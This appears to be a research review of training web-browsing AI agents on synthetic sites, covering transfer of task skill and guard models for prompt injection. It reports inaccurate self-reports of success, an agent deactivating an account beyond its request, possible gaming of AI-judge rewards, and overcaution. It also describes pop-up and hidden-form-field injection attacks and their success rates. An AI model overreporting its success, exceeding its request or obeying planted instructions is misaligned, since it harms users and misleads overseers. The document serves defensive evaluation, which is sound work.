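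Training without accounts limits the attacks an agent sees, because an injection can't change the recovery address of an account that doesn't exist. An agent might learn to ignore attempts to send it to another page, yet obey a well-disguised request to change an account setting. Even if attacks succeeded equally often with and without an account, the harm could be far greater with one, because an attacker could steal the account instead of just wasting a few minutes of the user's time with a wrong search result.

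Ramesh and colleagues had to solve the practical problem of giving every run the same account in the same condition, on sites they didn't control. Their procedure works like this:

1. The researchers create a Google account for an invented person and use it to open accounts on the other sites.
2. Before each run, their software copies a browser profile that is already signed in. If a site has ended the session, the software replays a recorded login.
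3. The software then replays recorded clicks to put the relevant setting in its starting position.
4. The agent takes over and receives the user's request.

The agent therefore works inside a real account but never signs in by itself. The researchers also left out sites that require two-factor login, biometric checks or financial identity details, so the test doesn't cover the most heavily protected accounts.

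As a controlled comparison on live sites, the agent received the same request twice in 62 tasks, once with the setting initially on and once with it initially off. Most requests were to turn something off, so the agent had to click if the setting was on but often didn't need to if it was already off. The table shows how four of the eight models did when they had to find the settings page themselves.

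| Model | Completed from both positions | Only when it started on | Only when it started off | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 19 | 8 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 17 | 9 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 25 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did clearly better when they had to switch a setting off than when it was already off. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that models often misread a setting that is already correct and change it. GPT-5.1 didn't show this difference, and Gemini 3 Pro rarely had trouble with either position. Some of the differences are probably due to chance, because each model tried each version only once. When the researchers repeated a selection of 98 tasks, weighted towards earlier failures, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90% of them at least once in three attempts but only 51% all three times.

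This test measured task success, with no injections. A plausible hypothesis is that agents that tend to make unnecessary changes are also easier to hijack, since an injected instruction to change settings would match what they are already inclined to do.

Anyone who adds injections to a site with accounts needs a comparison run without the injection and a record of the account's starting state. Gemini 2.5 Flash deactivated a Pinterest account when the user had only asked it to sign out. If an injection on the page had requested deactivation, a test without the comparison run would have counted this mistake as a successful attack. Similarly, if the attacker wants a profile to be public and it already is, a check of the final state alone will show success even if the agent did nothing.

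### Pop-ups

Some pop-ups on live sites block the page until the visitor answers. Ramesh and colleagues give the example of puma.com, where visitors have to respond to a cookie banner before they can use the shop. The Gemini agent in Chrome accepted the cookies on its own during a larger task, but refused to reject them when the user directly asked. The researchers noticed the same behaviour in Comet, Perplexity's browser.

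Cookie settings can also be hard to operate. Without directions, the models completed between 2 (Gemma 3 27B) and 19 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of 24 cookie tasks on eight live sites. On Docker's site, GPT-5 mini made the right choices and then kept opening and closing the cookie notice until it ran out of steps. These results measure only task success, but they show that an agent has to do more with pop-ups than close them.

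#### The 2024 pop-up attacks

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) measured both resistance and task success. They placed hostile pop-ups in 72 easy tasks from VisualWebArena and 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, a test suite for desktop computers. Each pop-up had a headline to attract attention, an instruction to click, and a banner that looked like an "OK" button. When the agent also received a text description of the screen, the pop-up had a hidden description too.

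The attack success rate is the share of steps with a pop-up on the screen in which the agent clicked the pop-up. Across five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the rate was 62% to 78% on the websites and 80% to 100% on the desktop.

The test software ignored clicks on the pop-ups, so the agent lost a step but stayed on the page. Even so, GPT-4o's task success on the websites fell from 63.9% to 45.8%. On the desktop, where tasks needed more steps, the success rate of GPT-4 Turbo given labelled screenshots and a text description fell from 52% to 8%. A real pop-up could have sent the agent to another site or started a download, so these drops understate the likely damage.

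In the default version, the headline summarised the user's own request, which a real attacker usually wouldn't know. Zhang and colleagues then changed only the headline. The table gives the share of steps at which the agent clicked.

| Headline of the pop-up | Desktop, screenshot only (GPT-4 Turbo) | Desktop, labels and text (GPT-4 Turbo) | Websites, labels and text (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the user's request | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
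| False virus alert | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Guess at the request, based on the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |

On the websites, the attack worked mostly because it matched the user's task. A generic virus alert hardly worked. A trainer who fills pages with generic warnings and prize offers would therefore teach agents to resist pop-ups that some of them already ignore, and might leave out the kind that fools them.

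Other changes had smaller or less consistent effects. Replacing the "OK" banner with the word "ADVERTISEMENT" lowered the click rate from 93.3% to 66.5% for the desktop agent that saw only screenshots, and from 91.8% to 77.9% for the agent with labels. Replacing exact coordinates with "click here" cut the screenshot agent's rate to 11.3%, apparently more because it had trouble locating the pop-up than because it was cautious. The agent with labels still clicked on 72.8% of steps. Telling agents to ignore pop-ups, or adding an advertising notice, reduced the click rate by at most a quarter.

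#### Later results

Pop-ups still worked on newer models in 2025. Ying and colleagues report that pop-up attacks achieved the attacker's goal in 77% to 100% of tasks across the nine models they tested, including 97% for GPT-5 and 93% for Claude Sonnet 4. They also had a language model judge from each agent's initial reasoning whether it had already accepted the attack. For pop-ups, GPT-5's rate was the same at that stage as at the end, so it hardly ever recovered after accepting the attack. Planted text was easier to recover from, and Aguvis initially accepted it in 53% of tasks but never completed the attacker's goal.

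Kara and colleagues also ran a pop-up test on the 112 REAL tasks. Their pop-up promised free bitcoin and had a large green button that led to an unrelated site. GPT-4o clicked the button in 97% of tasks, the open model GPT-OSS in 98% and Qwen2.5-VL in 87%. Some agents then tried to continue the user's task on the wrong site, and one typed "laptop" into its search bar. The researchers considered it best for the agent to report from the start that the task was impossible, which suggests that the pop-up left no safe way to continue. They also say, without giving figures, that agents usually responded correctly to harmless pop-ups with a close button.

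These percentages can't be compared with those from 2024 to show a trend, even though they look similar, because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues counted steps with a click, Kara and colleagues counted tasks with a click, and Ying and colleagues counted tasks in which the attacker reached the final goal. For example, an agent that clicks a pop-up on 60% of steps will click at least once in about 99% of five-step tasks, if the steps are independent.

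All of these models are at least a year old. Newer ones may instead be overcautious, like the Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent in *Conartist*.

#### How an agent can learn the wrong rule

The pop-up experiments contained attacks on every page, so an agent that ignored all pop-ups would have got a perfect score for resistance. Training can have the same flaw. Suppose a trainer builds 1,000 pages, of which 500 have a hostile pop-up and 500 have none. A model could learn either of two rules:

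- Ignore every pop-up.
- Check where the pop-up comes from and whether its request fits the task, then answer it or close it.

Both rules lead to an attack success rate of 0% and let the agent finish every task. The reward depends only on these results, so the training doesn't favour the more careful rule. The model may well learn to ignore every pop-up, because that takes less work.

The agent then receives 1,000 tasks on live sites. In 300 of the tasks, a consent banner blocks the page until the visitor answers it. In another 10, a hostile pop-up appears. These numbers are invented, and the agent makes no other mistakes.

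| Rule | Attack success, training | Completion, training | Attack success, live | Completion, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every pop-up | 0% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Check each pop-up | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The agent that ignores every pop-up fails on all 300 consent banners, even though its resistance to injection has carried over perfectly. A tester who reported only attack success would miss this failure. A guard model could also learn to treat pop-ups as attacks and raise a false alarm on every banner.

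The obvious remedy is to include pop-ups that the agent must answer. If 250 of the 500 training pop-ups were genuine consent banners, an agent that ignored every pop-up would fail on a quarter of the pages. WebForge's generated sites already have harmless banners and advertisements that a trainer could use for this.

The trainer would still have to give both groups the same range of colours, positions, wording and buttons, so that the agent can tell them apart only by what it is being asked to do and by whom. If every genuine pop-up mentions cookies and every hostile one mentions a prize, the agent can learn to treat the word "cookies" as a sign that a pop-up is genuine, and an attacker can put that word in a hostile one.

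Ordinary web training could also produce the reverse mistake. If pressing the largest button always lets an agent continue its task, the agent may learn to press the largest button. Kara and colleagues saw agents handle harmless pop-ups but click the hostile one, which would be consistent with this explanation. They didn't examine how the models had learned to handle pop-ups, so the explanation remains a guess.

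### Layout drift

Live sites change without notice, sometimes during an experiment. While Ramesh and colleagues were running their tests, the game shop Steam renamed a menu entry from "Cookies and Browsing" to "Data and Browsing". Changes like this can break the recorded clicks that set up an account. The researchers estimate that recording and testing a new sequence takes about two minutes once somebody has noticed the change.

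An agent trained on a fixed layout may learn to distrust a place on the page instead of the text, as it may with a template's comment slot. If a redesign then moves the comments next to the order button, the same injection would appear in a place the agent has learned to trust.

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) changes one part of a page's layout while keeping the user's request and the conditions for success the same. It uses six mock sites in Russian: a marketplace, a bookshop, a grocery service, a rail booking site, a hotel search and a store for personal documents. On the rail site, for example, the agent may have to choose a departure date from a pop-up calendar in one version of a task and enter it in the browser's standard date field in another.

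The scoring makes this possible because each site records events such as "item added to basket" or "date selected", with details such as the quantity or the day. Both versions of the date control produce the same event, so a program can check the result without knowing which version the agent used. The 152 tasks have 521 conditions in total, and an agent must meet all of a task's conditions to pass it.

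The collection has 65 original tasks and 87 variants, which Emelyanov and colleagues made from 25 of the originals. They count 82 of the variants as changing exactly one control, but 12 of these only switch the site to a dark colour theme. The other 70 change how a control works or looks. The remaining five variants change three controls at once.

They define the sensitivity gap for an agent and a control as follows:

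sensitivity gap = success rate on the original tasks − success rate on their variants

For example, if an agent completes seven of eight tasks with the pop-up calendar and six of the same eight with the standard date field, the gap is 87.5% − 75% = 12.5 percentage points. This gap comes from one task, so a reliable estimate would need more tasks or repeated runs. A positive gap also can't show exactly what caused the difficulty, because a new control can change the page's code, the number of clicks and the position of everything around it.

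Emelyanov and colleagues haven't published any sensitivity gaps. Their leaderboard covers 24 combinations of model and agent software, each run once, but it scores the original tasks and the variants together. The best combination, Gemini 3.8 Flash with OpenManus, passed 82.2% of all tasks. WebPageBench offers a controlled design for studying layout, but there are no published measurements of layout's effect so far.

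The leaderboard does show that an agent's own report of success is unreliable. GPT-5.6 Luna, also with OpenManus, reported finishing every task, but only 59% passed the check against the event log. With the OpenHands software instead, the same model reported finishing 63.8% and passed 62.5%. The software around a model can therefore make a large difference, so a test of layout has to use the same software throughout.

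All of these results measure task success. To test resistance, researchers could put the same injection on the original page and on each variant, then compare the attack success rates. The event log would also record actions that the agent took for the attacker and later undid, which a check of the final state would miss.

Such a test would cover only part of layout drift, because it compares designs that exist at the same time, on mock sites that don't change over time. TimeWarp comes closer to testing change over time, since its front ends come from different versions of the web. Adding a fixed injection to that approach would show whether an agent trained on an older design still resists the same text after a redesign.

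## Does ordinary web skill carry over from synthetic sites?

Agents trained on synthetic sites get better at ordinary tasks on live ones. All the recent training experiments below found an improvement, from about 5 percentage points to more than 20, although the largest figures depend heavily on how the researchers scored the runs. None of these experiments included prompt injection. Hashmi and colleagues did train agents against injections, and also tested their task skill in a browser.

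### An early test in a simulated shop

In *WebShop* (2022), Yao, Chen and colleagues built a simulated shop with 1.18 million real Amazon products and collected about 12,000 written shopping requests. The agent had to search, compare products, choose options such as size and colour, and buy something that matched the request. It learned first by imitating human shoppers, then by reinforcement learning. The best agent fully succeeded on 29% of requests in the simulator, while human experts managed 59%.

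The researchers then ran their agents on amazon.com and ebay.com without further training and found what they called non-trivial transfer. Amazon was a favourable test because the simulator contained products from Amazon. The agents also read a simplified text version of each live page, so the experiment tested their shopping decisions more than their ability to handle scripts, pop-ups and unfamiliar layouts.

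### Training on generated sites

Later experiments begin with models that can already operate a browser. The four discussed here all improve these models with a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which an agent attempts the same task several times and training makes the actions from above-average attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, none is above average, so the agent learns nothing from that task.

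In *INFINITEWEB*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by giving partial credit. When the task is to sign up for a restaurant's newsletter, the agent earns 0.35 for submitting the right details, 0.30 if the site stores a matching record, and 0.35 for reaching the confirmation. They ran an agent on 4,000 generated tasks, four times each. With partial credit, scores differed among the four attempts for 767 tasks, compared with 174 when only complete success counted.

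Their system, InfiniteWeb, starts from a short description and a screenshot of a real page, both drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A language model writes the tasks first and then a site that supports them. Zhang and colleagues used 600 of these tasks to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model for operating screens. They tested it on three collections:

- Online-Mind2Web, which Xue and colleagues introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?*, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. A language model judges the results.
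- OSWorld uses real desktop programs in a sandbox.
- MobileWorld uses phone apps in a sandbox.

The control was the same model trained on 600 tasks from sites written by Claude Code, a general coding agent. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Before training | After training on InfiniteWeb sites | After training on Claude Code sites |
|---|---|---|---|
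| Online-Mind2Web (live) | 23.0% | 28.7% | 23.7% |
| OSWorld (sandbox) | 24.5% | 31.4% | 25.2% |
| MobileWorld (sandbox) | 6.4% | 10.3% | 5.1% |

The live gain of 5.7 points is well above the variation between runs, which was about one point. The live score also rose with more training, from 25.3% after 200 tasks to 27.3% after 400.

The control shows that practice on generated sites isn't enough by itself. The control's Claude Code sites averaged 4.9 pages, compared with 12.6 for InfiniteWeb. They also had more inconsistencies between pages, and their functions were less complete. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences, so it doesn't show whether the agent needed more pages, more reliable ones or more realistic ones.

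The gains on desktop programs suggest that the agent learned general working habits as well as facts about websites. Zhang and colleagues looked at tasks that the original model failed in every run and the trained model completed in every run. When told to switch a code editor to Arabic, the original model gave up after five steps because it couldn't see Arabic in the list, while the trained model kept looking. In an email task, the original model attached the file correctly, then spent the rest of the run opening and closing the file picker. When told to install Spotify, the original model stopped at the search results, while the trained model clicked "Install", entered a password when prompted, and waited for the installation to finish.

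#### Real recordings and varied imitations

*Weblica*, from Apple, compares generated sites with recordings of real ones. The recordings do more than an ordinary captured page because software saves all the traffic between a browser and a website and replays it later, so links and menus still work if the recording covers them. Some requests contain a timestamp or session code that changes on every visit, so the software ignores those parts when it matches a request to a saved response. *Weblica* kept only the recordings in which an existing agent could finish its task, about 15,600 in total.

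To generate each site, the builders gave Claude Code a skill to exercise, such as choosing a date, along with one of 1,160 subjects and one of 961 visual styles. They found that the sites converged on a narrow range of designs and content when the subject and style weren't sampled, but they give no scores for an agent trained on these more uniform sites. The final training collection has 2,560 generated environments and 44,227 tasks.

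The main agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads screenshots. It was first trained to imitate 51,700 successful runs by a larger model, then trained offline with reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o judging its attempts. The table gives success rates for a single attempt of up to 30 steps.

| Test | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | 28.6% | 39.2% | 10.6 points |
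| DeepShop (live shops) | 24.1% | 34.2% | 10.1 points |
| WebTailBench (live, less common tasks) | 21.8% | 33.5% | 11.7 points |
| Weblica's own unseen sites (generated) | 56.9% | 70.6% | 13.7 points |

The average gain on live sites is 10.8 points, about 80% of the gain on generated sites. This ratio is only a rough measure of transfer because the live and generated tests have different tasks.

Some of the improvement may also have come from real sites. The imitation-stage runs appear to have taken place on the live web, since the builders mention timeouts and websites that had changed. However, reinforcement learning also improved the models when the builders skipped the imitation stage, so the offline environments did contribute. The builders also chose the skills for their generated sites by studying an agent's attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks. This could have raised scores on that test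 in particular, but the gains on the other two live tests are about as large.

Agents trained only on generated sites scored higher than those trained only on recordings on Online-Mind2Web (39.2% against 35.3%) and WebTailBench (33.5% against 30.2%). Training on recordings gave slightly better results on DeepShop, but the difference was no larger than the variation between runs. The generated-only results are identical to the main agent's, and the builders say that their early attempts to mix the two sources brought no further improvement.

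This is surprising because the recordings contain real pages. One possible reason is that the recordings only include tasks that an agent could already do. They also handle lasting changes badly, such as adding items to a cart, while generated sites can store these changes in the browser. For ordinary skill, a working imitation may be better practice than a real page that only partly works. This may not hold for injection training, where the surrounding text on a real page could matter more.

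### Synthetic training compared with real training

An improvement over an untrained model shows that practice on synthetic sites helps, but not what the agent would have learned from real websites. Two experiments compare the two kinds of training.

#### Copies of websites

*WebHarbor* has 153 reconstructed websites with 3,518 tasks. Coding agents built the sites, and volunteers compared them with the originals and worked through the tasks. In a pilot with 26 sites, human reviewers found visual defects in 13 and broken or shallow interactions in 14.

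The builders trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,288 tasks across 123 of the copies. They compared it with OpenWebRL-4B, which another team had trained on 2,102 tasks across 704 live websites. Both training runs started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and used the same type of reward, GPT-4.1's judgment of the final answer. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

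| Test | Scored by | Starting model | Trained on live sites | Trained on copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live) | Language model | 60.2% | 74.1% | 81.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | Language model | 47.0% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| WebArena, 226 tasks (sandbox) | Program | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |
| WebArena without automatic login | Program | 21.2% | 16.8% | 26.1% |
| WebHarbor's own 306 test tasks (sandbox) | Program | 29.1% | 19.7% | 30.0% |

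The agent trained on copies did best on every test. The WebVoyager result is the better evidence of transfer to unfamiliar sites, because the training set excluded copies of all 15 WebVoyager sites. It included copies of most Online-Mind2Web sites, though not the benchmark's tasks.

But the size of the gain varies widely by test. Training on copies added 21 to 23 points on the two live tests and only 0.9 points on WebHarbor's own test. Dividing the live gain by the WebHarbor gain gives a transfer ratio of about 25, but the agent can't have learned 25 times as much about live sites as about the copies it trained on.

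The scoring probably explains part of this. On WebHarbor's own test, the gain was 0.9 points when programs scored the tasks and 6.0 points when an AI judge scored the same tasks. A language model's judgment also determined the agent's reward in training, so the agent may have learned to give answers that such judges accept. Alternatively, the programs may have rejected some valid solutions, a risk the builders acknowledge. The tasks also differ. Most Online-Mind2Web tasks involve finding information, while many of WebHarbor's require the agent to log in or change something.

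The live comparison has other weaknesses. The scores for the starting model and the live-trained agent come from the OpenWebRL paper, so the sites may have changed before the WebHarbor team tested its agent. The scores also exclude runs invalidated by a CAPTCHA or similar obstacle. Only 139 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks were valid for all three agents, and 128 of those were requests for information. On these 128 tasks, the agent trained on copies beat the starting model by 15.1 points, compared with 23.4 points in the headline scores.

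The live-trained agent scored below the starting model on all three sandbox tests. Live sites may have given it little practice with logging in and making lasting changes, so training on the real web could have narrowed its skills. But the two agents trained on different tasks as well as different kinds of site, so the difference between them can't be attributed to realism alone.

#### Matched training in WeChat

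Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) control for this in *GUI-GENESIS* by training agents on the same 969 tasks in real apps and in synthetic copies. The real apps are WeChat mini-apps, small programs that run inside the Chinese messaging app and let people do things like order food or book a ride. They aren't public websites, but like websites they have changing content, logins and remote servers.

The team built a separate copy for each task:

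1. An existing agent attempts the task in the real mini-app, and software saves its screenshots and actions. Failed attempts are useful too, because they show how the app looks and how its pages connect.
2. A code-writing model uses the recording to build a small web application for that one task. It has to include several plausible wrong choices alongside the right one. Local data replaces all network requests.
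3. The model writes a reward function that checks the application's stored data. If the task is to order a beef burger without onions, the function might give half the reward for the burger and half for leaving out the onions.
4. The model reviews its code and writes a script that tries to complete the task in a browser. If the copy fails, the model starts again, up to five times.

About 83% of the copies passed these checks. Cao and colleagues kept the last version of each copy that failed, so that the agents in the copies would have the same set of tasks as the agent in the real apps.

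All the agents started from the same version of Qwen-2.5-VL-32B, which had already learned from saved screens. One agent trained in the real mini-apps, with a vision-language model judging its success from the screen. A second trained in the copies with the same kind of judge, and a third trained in the copies with the reward functions. All of them then attempted 149 new tasks in the real mini-apps, where people scored the results, and in synthetic copies of those tasks. The table shows the number of tasks each agent completed, calculated from the published percentages.

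| Training | Real mini-apps, scored by people | Copies, scored by program | Copies, scored by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55 (36.9%) | 58 (38.9%) | 95 (63.8%) |
| Real mini-apps, model as judge | 61 (40.9%) | 66 (44.3%) | 95 (63.8%) |
| Copies, model as judge | 62 (41.6%) | 71 (47.7%) | 104 (69.8%) |
| Copies, reward functions | 63 (42.3%) | 73 (49.0%) | 107 (71.8%) |

The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison because only the training environment differs between them. The agent trained in copies of the apps completed one more real task than the one trained in the real apps. Replacing the judge with reward functions added one more completed task.

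Cao and colleagues say that their best agent, trained in copies of apps, outperforms one trained in the real apps by 3.27%. This is a relative figure, equal to two tasks out of 149. The difference is too small to establish that training in the copies was better. They suggest that network delays, unstable apps and mistaken judgments made training in the real apps less effective, which may be true.

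Even the gain of eight tasks over the starting model is uncertain, because the published totals don't show how many tasks each agent gained and lost. Eight gains and no losses would be unlikely to happen by chance, but chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 gains and 12 losses about one time in five. Based on these results, synthetic training could be as good as real training for these tasks, somewhat better, or somewhat worse.

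The best agent gained 15 tasks on the copies and eight on the real apps, a transfer ratio of 0.53. It led the agent trained in real apps by seven tasks on the copies but only two on the real apps, so most of that lead was specific to the synthetic environment. The ratio is approximate because the two sets of scores come from different methods.

The results also depend on the scoring method. The vision-language model passed the starting agent on 95 of the synthetic tasks, while the reward functions passed it on 58. In one ride-booking example, the agent chose the wrong intermediate stops and the vision-language model didn't detect the error. Such a model could also miss a small change caused by an injection, such as a different delivery address.

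The test tasks were new, but some of the apps may have been familiar from training. The copies also omitted some difficulties of real apps, such as the pop-ups and loading screens that, Cao and colleagues note, sometimes added steps to tasks. Still, the practical case for copies is strong even if they teach no more skill than real apps would. Building all 1,118 copies, including those for the tests, cost about $302. One pass of training in real apps would cost an estimated $28,000 or more, mostly for renting devices, and each interaction would take 4.8 seconds instead of 0.4.

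### Sandbox scores and live scores

An agent can perform better on live sites after training and still do much worse there than in a sandbox. *WebHarbor* compares four agents on the live WebVoyager benchmark and on its own copies of the benchmark's 15 sites.

| Agent | Live sites | Copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 points |
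| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 points |
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 points |

The builders attribute the lower live scores to changed content and access restrictions. In their own experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, and changes to websites had made 22% of WebVoyager tasks outdated. A lower live score therefore does not necessarily mean that the agent lacks skill.

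The four agents rank in the same order on both kinds of site, but the gaps between their scores differ. The larger Qwen model leads GPT-5.1 by 10.5 points on the live sites and by 1.7 points on the copies. Someone who used the copies to choose between them would pick the better agent but would think the choice hardly mattered.

*ScaleWoB* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents ranked in the same order on simulated and real apps. The study tested five existing agents, without training any, on 120 tasks in 63 simulated phone apps, then on 20 similar tasks in 17 real apps, where people judged the runs. On the simulated apps, the agents scored between 9.2% and 42.5%, while humans completed 92.1% of tasks. The agents differed so much that even a rough imitation of real apps might rank them correctly, and the real-app scores are coarse because each task is worth five percentage points.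 The matching rankings support using the simulated apps to compare agents, but they can't show how often a particular agent will succeed in a real app.

An agent can score lower on synthetic sites than on live ones. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 7.4% of the tasks on InfiniteWeb's generated sites before training, compared with 23.0% on the live sites of Online-Mind2Web. The InfiniteWeb tasks were probably harder, so this difference is weak evidence of how realistic the generated sites are.

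The WeChat experiment allows a better comparison because it used the same 149 instructions in the copies and the real apps. The starting model completed three more tasks in the copies than in the real apps. After training in copies with reward functions, the difference grew to ten tasks. Both scores improved, but the score in the copies improved more, so a developer who looked only at the copies would have overestimated the progress in the real apps.

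### Why skill can carry over when robustness doesn't

A skill test measures average performance on ordinary pages. Suppose an agent has learned to use 19 of the 20 common kinds of date picker, and the other kind was missing from its training. If all 20 are equally common, the agent will still complete about 95% of the tasks that need a date picker.

Now suppose the agent has learned to resist 19 of 20 styles of injection but always obeys the last one. In a test that uses every style equally often, the attack success rate is 5%. But an attacker who discovers the weakness can use that style every time and raise the rate to 100%. The agent has learned the same proportion of what it needed in both cases, but only an attacker can deliberately target what it hasn't learned.

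The attacker doesn't need to know the weakness in advance if there is a way to keep trying. If each new wording has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 64 wordings works is

1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 47%

Real wordings wouldn't be independent, but *BrowseSafe++* found a similar pattern when its attacker could revise a failed injection. Repeated attempts also help with ordinary tasks if the user, like the attacker, can discard the failures. *Weblica* reports that its agent completed 39.2% of Online-Mind2Web tasks in a single attempt and 68.8% in at least one of eight attempts.

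Ordinary mistakes are also easier to recover from than successful prompt injections. An agent that opens the wrong menu can close it and look elsewhere, so a small mismatch between a training page and a live one may add only a few steps. But if the agent sends a password to an attacker, good decisions later won't undo the damage.

Designers of both live and synthetic sites also usually want visitors to succeed, so they put search boxes, buttons and menus where people expect them. An agent can reuse what it learned on a copy because the real site follows many of the same conventions. Attackers, however, have no reason to follow the conventions of the training pages, and may look for cases where those conventions mislead the agent.

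The rewards in these experiments don't correct for this, because they train an agent to finish tasks on pages that contain no planted instructions. In the Spotify example, entering the password in the window that requested it was correct. An attacker could create a similar-looking window, and an agent that had learned to finish what it started might enter the password there too. This is a hypothesis, since none of the experiments tested it.

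Better skill could also make an agent safer. An agent that keeps better track of its user's request might notice when a page tries to change it, and one that gives up less easily might return to the task after a distraction. But Evtimov and colleagues warned that hijacking may become more effective as agents improve. Whether skill training raises or lowers the attack success rate depends on which effect is larger, and ordinary task scores can't show which.

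## Experiments on detectors trained on synthetic and real pages

Researchers can compare page sources more closely with guard models than with agents, because a guard model doesn't need a working site. They can run the same guard on generated, captured and cloned pages and score it the same way each time.

Papers on three guards describe their training pages in detail. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgentGuard*, trained a guard entirely on generated sites. *BrowseSafe*, whose model and data Perplexity has released, put text from real websites into templates. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, combined captured pages with imitations of applications such as webmail and social media. WARD shares several authors with WebAgentGuard, so it is partly a successor as well as a competitor.

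### Where the test pages come from

None of the tests ran on a live site. The table gives the source of the pages in each test set.

| Test set | Page source | Where the injection is | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard's own test | Generated | Random position in the page | 500 injected, 500 clean |
| BrowseSafe's own test | Real text in templated HTML | Hidden code or rewritten visible text | 3,680 pages |
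| Popup, as used for WARD | Captured, from 50 popular sites | Pop-up, in the screenshot only | 2,682 injected, 2,682 clean |
| EIA | Captured | Form field, in the HTML only | 1,414 injected |
| VPI-Bench | Cloned | Pop-ups, emails and messages | 306 injected |
| WASP | Cloned | Posts by other users | 84 injected |
| WARD-Test | Captured pages and imitation platforms | Pop-ups, banners, comments, emails and others | 1,500 injected, 1,500 clean |
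| WebArena | Cloned | None, so it measures false alarms | About 7,600 steps |

The Popup test adds artificial pop-ups to real web pages. WebAgentGuard and WARD each built their own version, using popular sites from the rankings of Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, and pop-ups modelled on the 2024 attack by Zhang, Yu and Yang. The two versions differ in difficulty.

*EIA* (Environmental Injection Attack; Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2025) also uses real pages. The researchers selected 177 steps in which an agent has to enter personal information, and adapted the matching pages by hand from Mind2Web's saved files. In one example, an agent buying a gift card has to type the recipient's name, and the attack adds a second field with text that presents it as the right place for the name. The field is transparent, so it hardly changes the screenshot, and a script sends whatever the agent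 types to the attacker. The attack stole the targeted information in up to 70% of steps. WARD's version of the test has 1,414 pages, presumably because the same step can have the false field in several positions. If so, many of the pages are near-duplicates, and the test is less varied than its size suggests.

For *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) hosted their own imitations of five services. They built the Amazon, Booking.com and BBC pages from real screenshots and placed the attacks in pop-ups, which account for 237 of the 306 cases. In the other 69, the attack arrives as an email or a message in an imitation email or messaging client. The pages look realistic, but they are imitations, so a good result on VPI-Bench is not evidence from the live web.

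### From generated pages to real ones

Chen and colleagues chose generated pages because real ones are hard to collect in large numbers and hard to control. They produced their data like this:

1. GPT-5 writes the HTML for a website on one of 164 topics, in one of 230 visual styles. It writes 20 pages for each topic, and the researchers check five of them for harmful content.
2. For the injected pages, a program inserts an instruction at a random position. The instructions come from Alpaca, a public collection of general requests for training chat models.
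3. The program saves a screenshot, then removes the CSS (the code for colours and layout), the scripts and the attributes of each HTML tag.
4. GPT-5 writes a user request that fits the page.

The guard was trained on 5,375 of these samples, first to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5 and then with a reward for each correct verdict in the required format.

Stripping the code shortens the input, and Chen and colleagues argue that agents don't perceive the removed parts directly. But one version of EIA hides its instruction in the aria-label attribute, which gives screen readers an element's name. An agent that reads the accessibility tree can receive this label, while a guard that reads only stripped HTML can't.

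The table shows recall before and after training. Both guards started from versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads text and images.

| Model | Own test (generated) | Popup (captured) | EIA (captured) | VPI-Bench (cloned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, before | 17.20% | 44.01% | 78.45% | 40.52% |
| WebAgentGuard-4B | 96.80% | 70.55% | 95.69% | 85.95% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before | 6.40% | 22.62% | 44.88% | 42.16% |
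| WebAgentGuard-8B | 98.40% | 90.18% | 93.71% | 87.58% |

Training on generated pages clearly helped on captured ones. The 8B model gained 92.0 points on its own test of generated pages and 67.6 on the captured pages in Popup, so about 73% of the gain carried over. The 4B model gained 79.6 and 26.5 points, so about 33% carried over. These ratios cover only the transfer from generated to captured pages, and the gain on live pages could be higher or lower.

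False alarms also increased. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the 8B guard flagged none of the 500 clean pages in its own test but about 8% of the clean pages in Popup. For the 4B guard, the rate rose from 0.4% to about 7%. The guards therefore made more errors of both kinds on the real pages. Changing the threshold could have reduced one kind only by increasing the other.

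The drop in recall can't be attributed to the pages alone, because the attacks changed too. In WebAgentGuard's own test, the injection is a general request that usually has nothing to do with the page. In Popup, it is a message designed to attract clicks. A guard could have learned to flag sentences that don't belong on the page, and missed pop-ups because they are common on real sites.

The result also depends on who built the test. For the WARD paper, Cao and colleagues ran the two guards on their own version of Popup and measured recall of 76.14% for the 8B model and 37.55% for the 4B model. These figures are 14 and 33 points below those of Chen and colleagues, although both teams put the same kind of attack on popular sites. The 14-point gap for the 8B model is larger than its original drop from 98.40% to 90.18%. This guard's drop from generated to captured pages could reasonably be anywhere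 from 8 to 22 points, and that range doesn't account for the change in attack.

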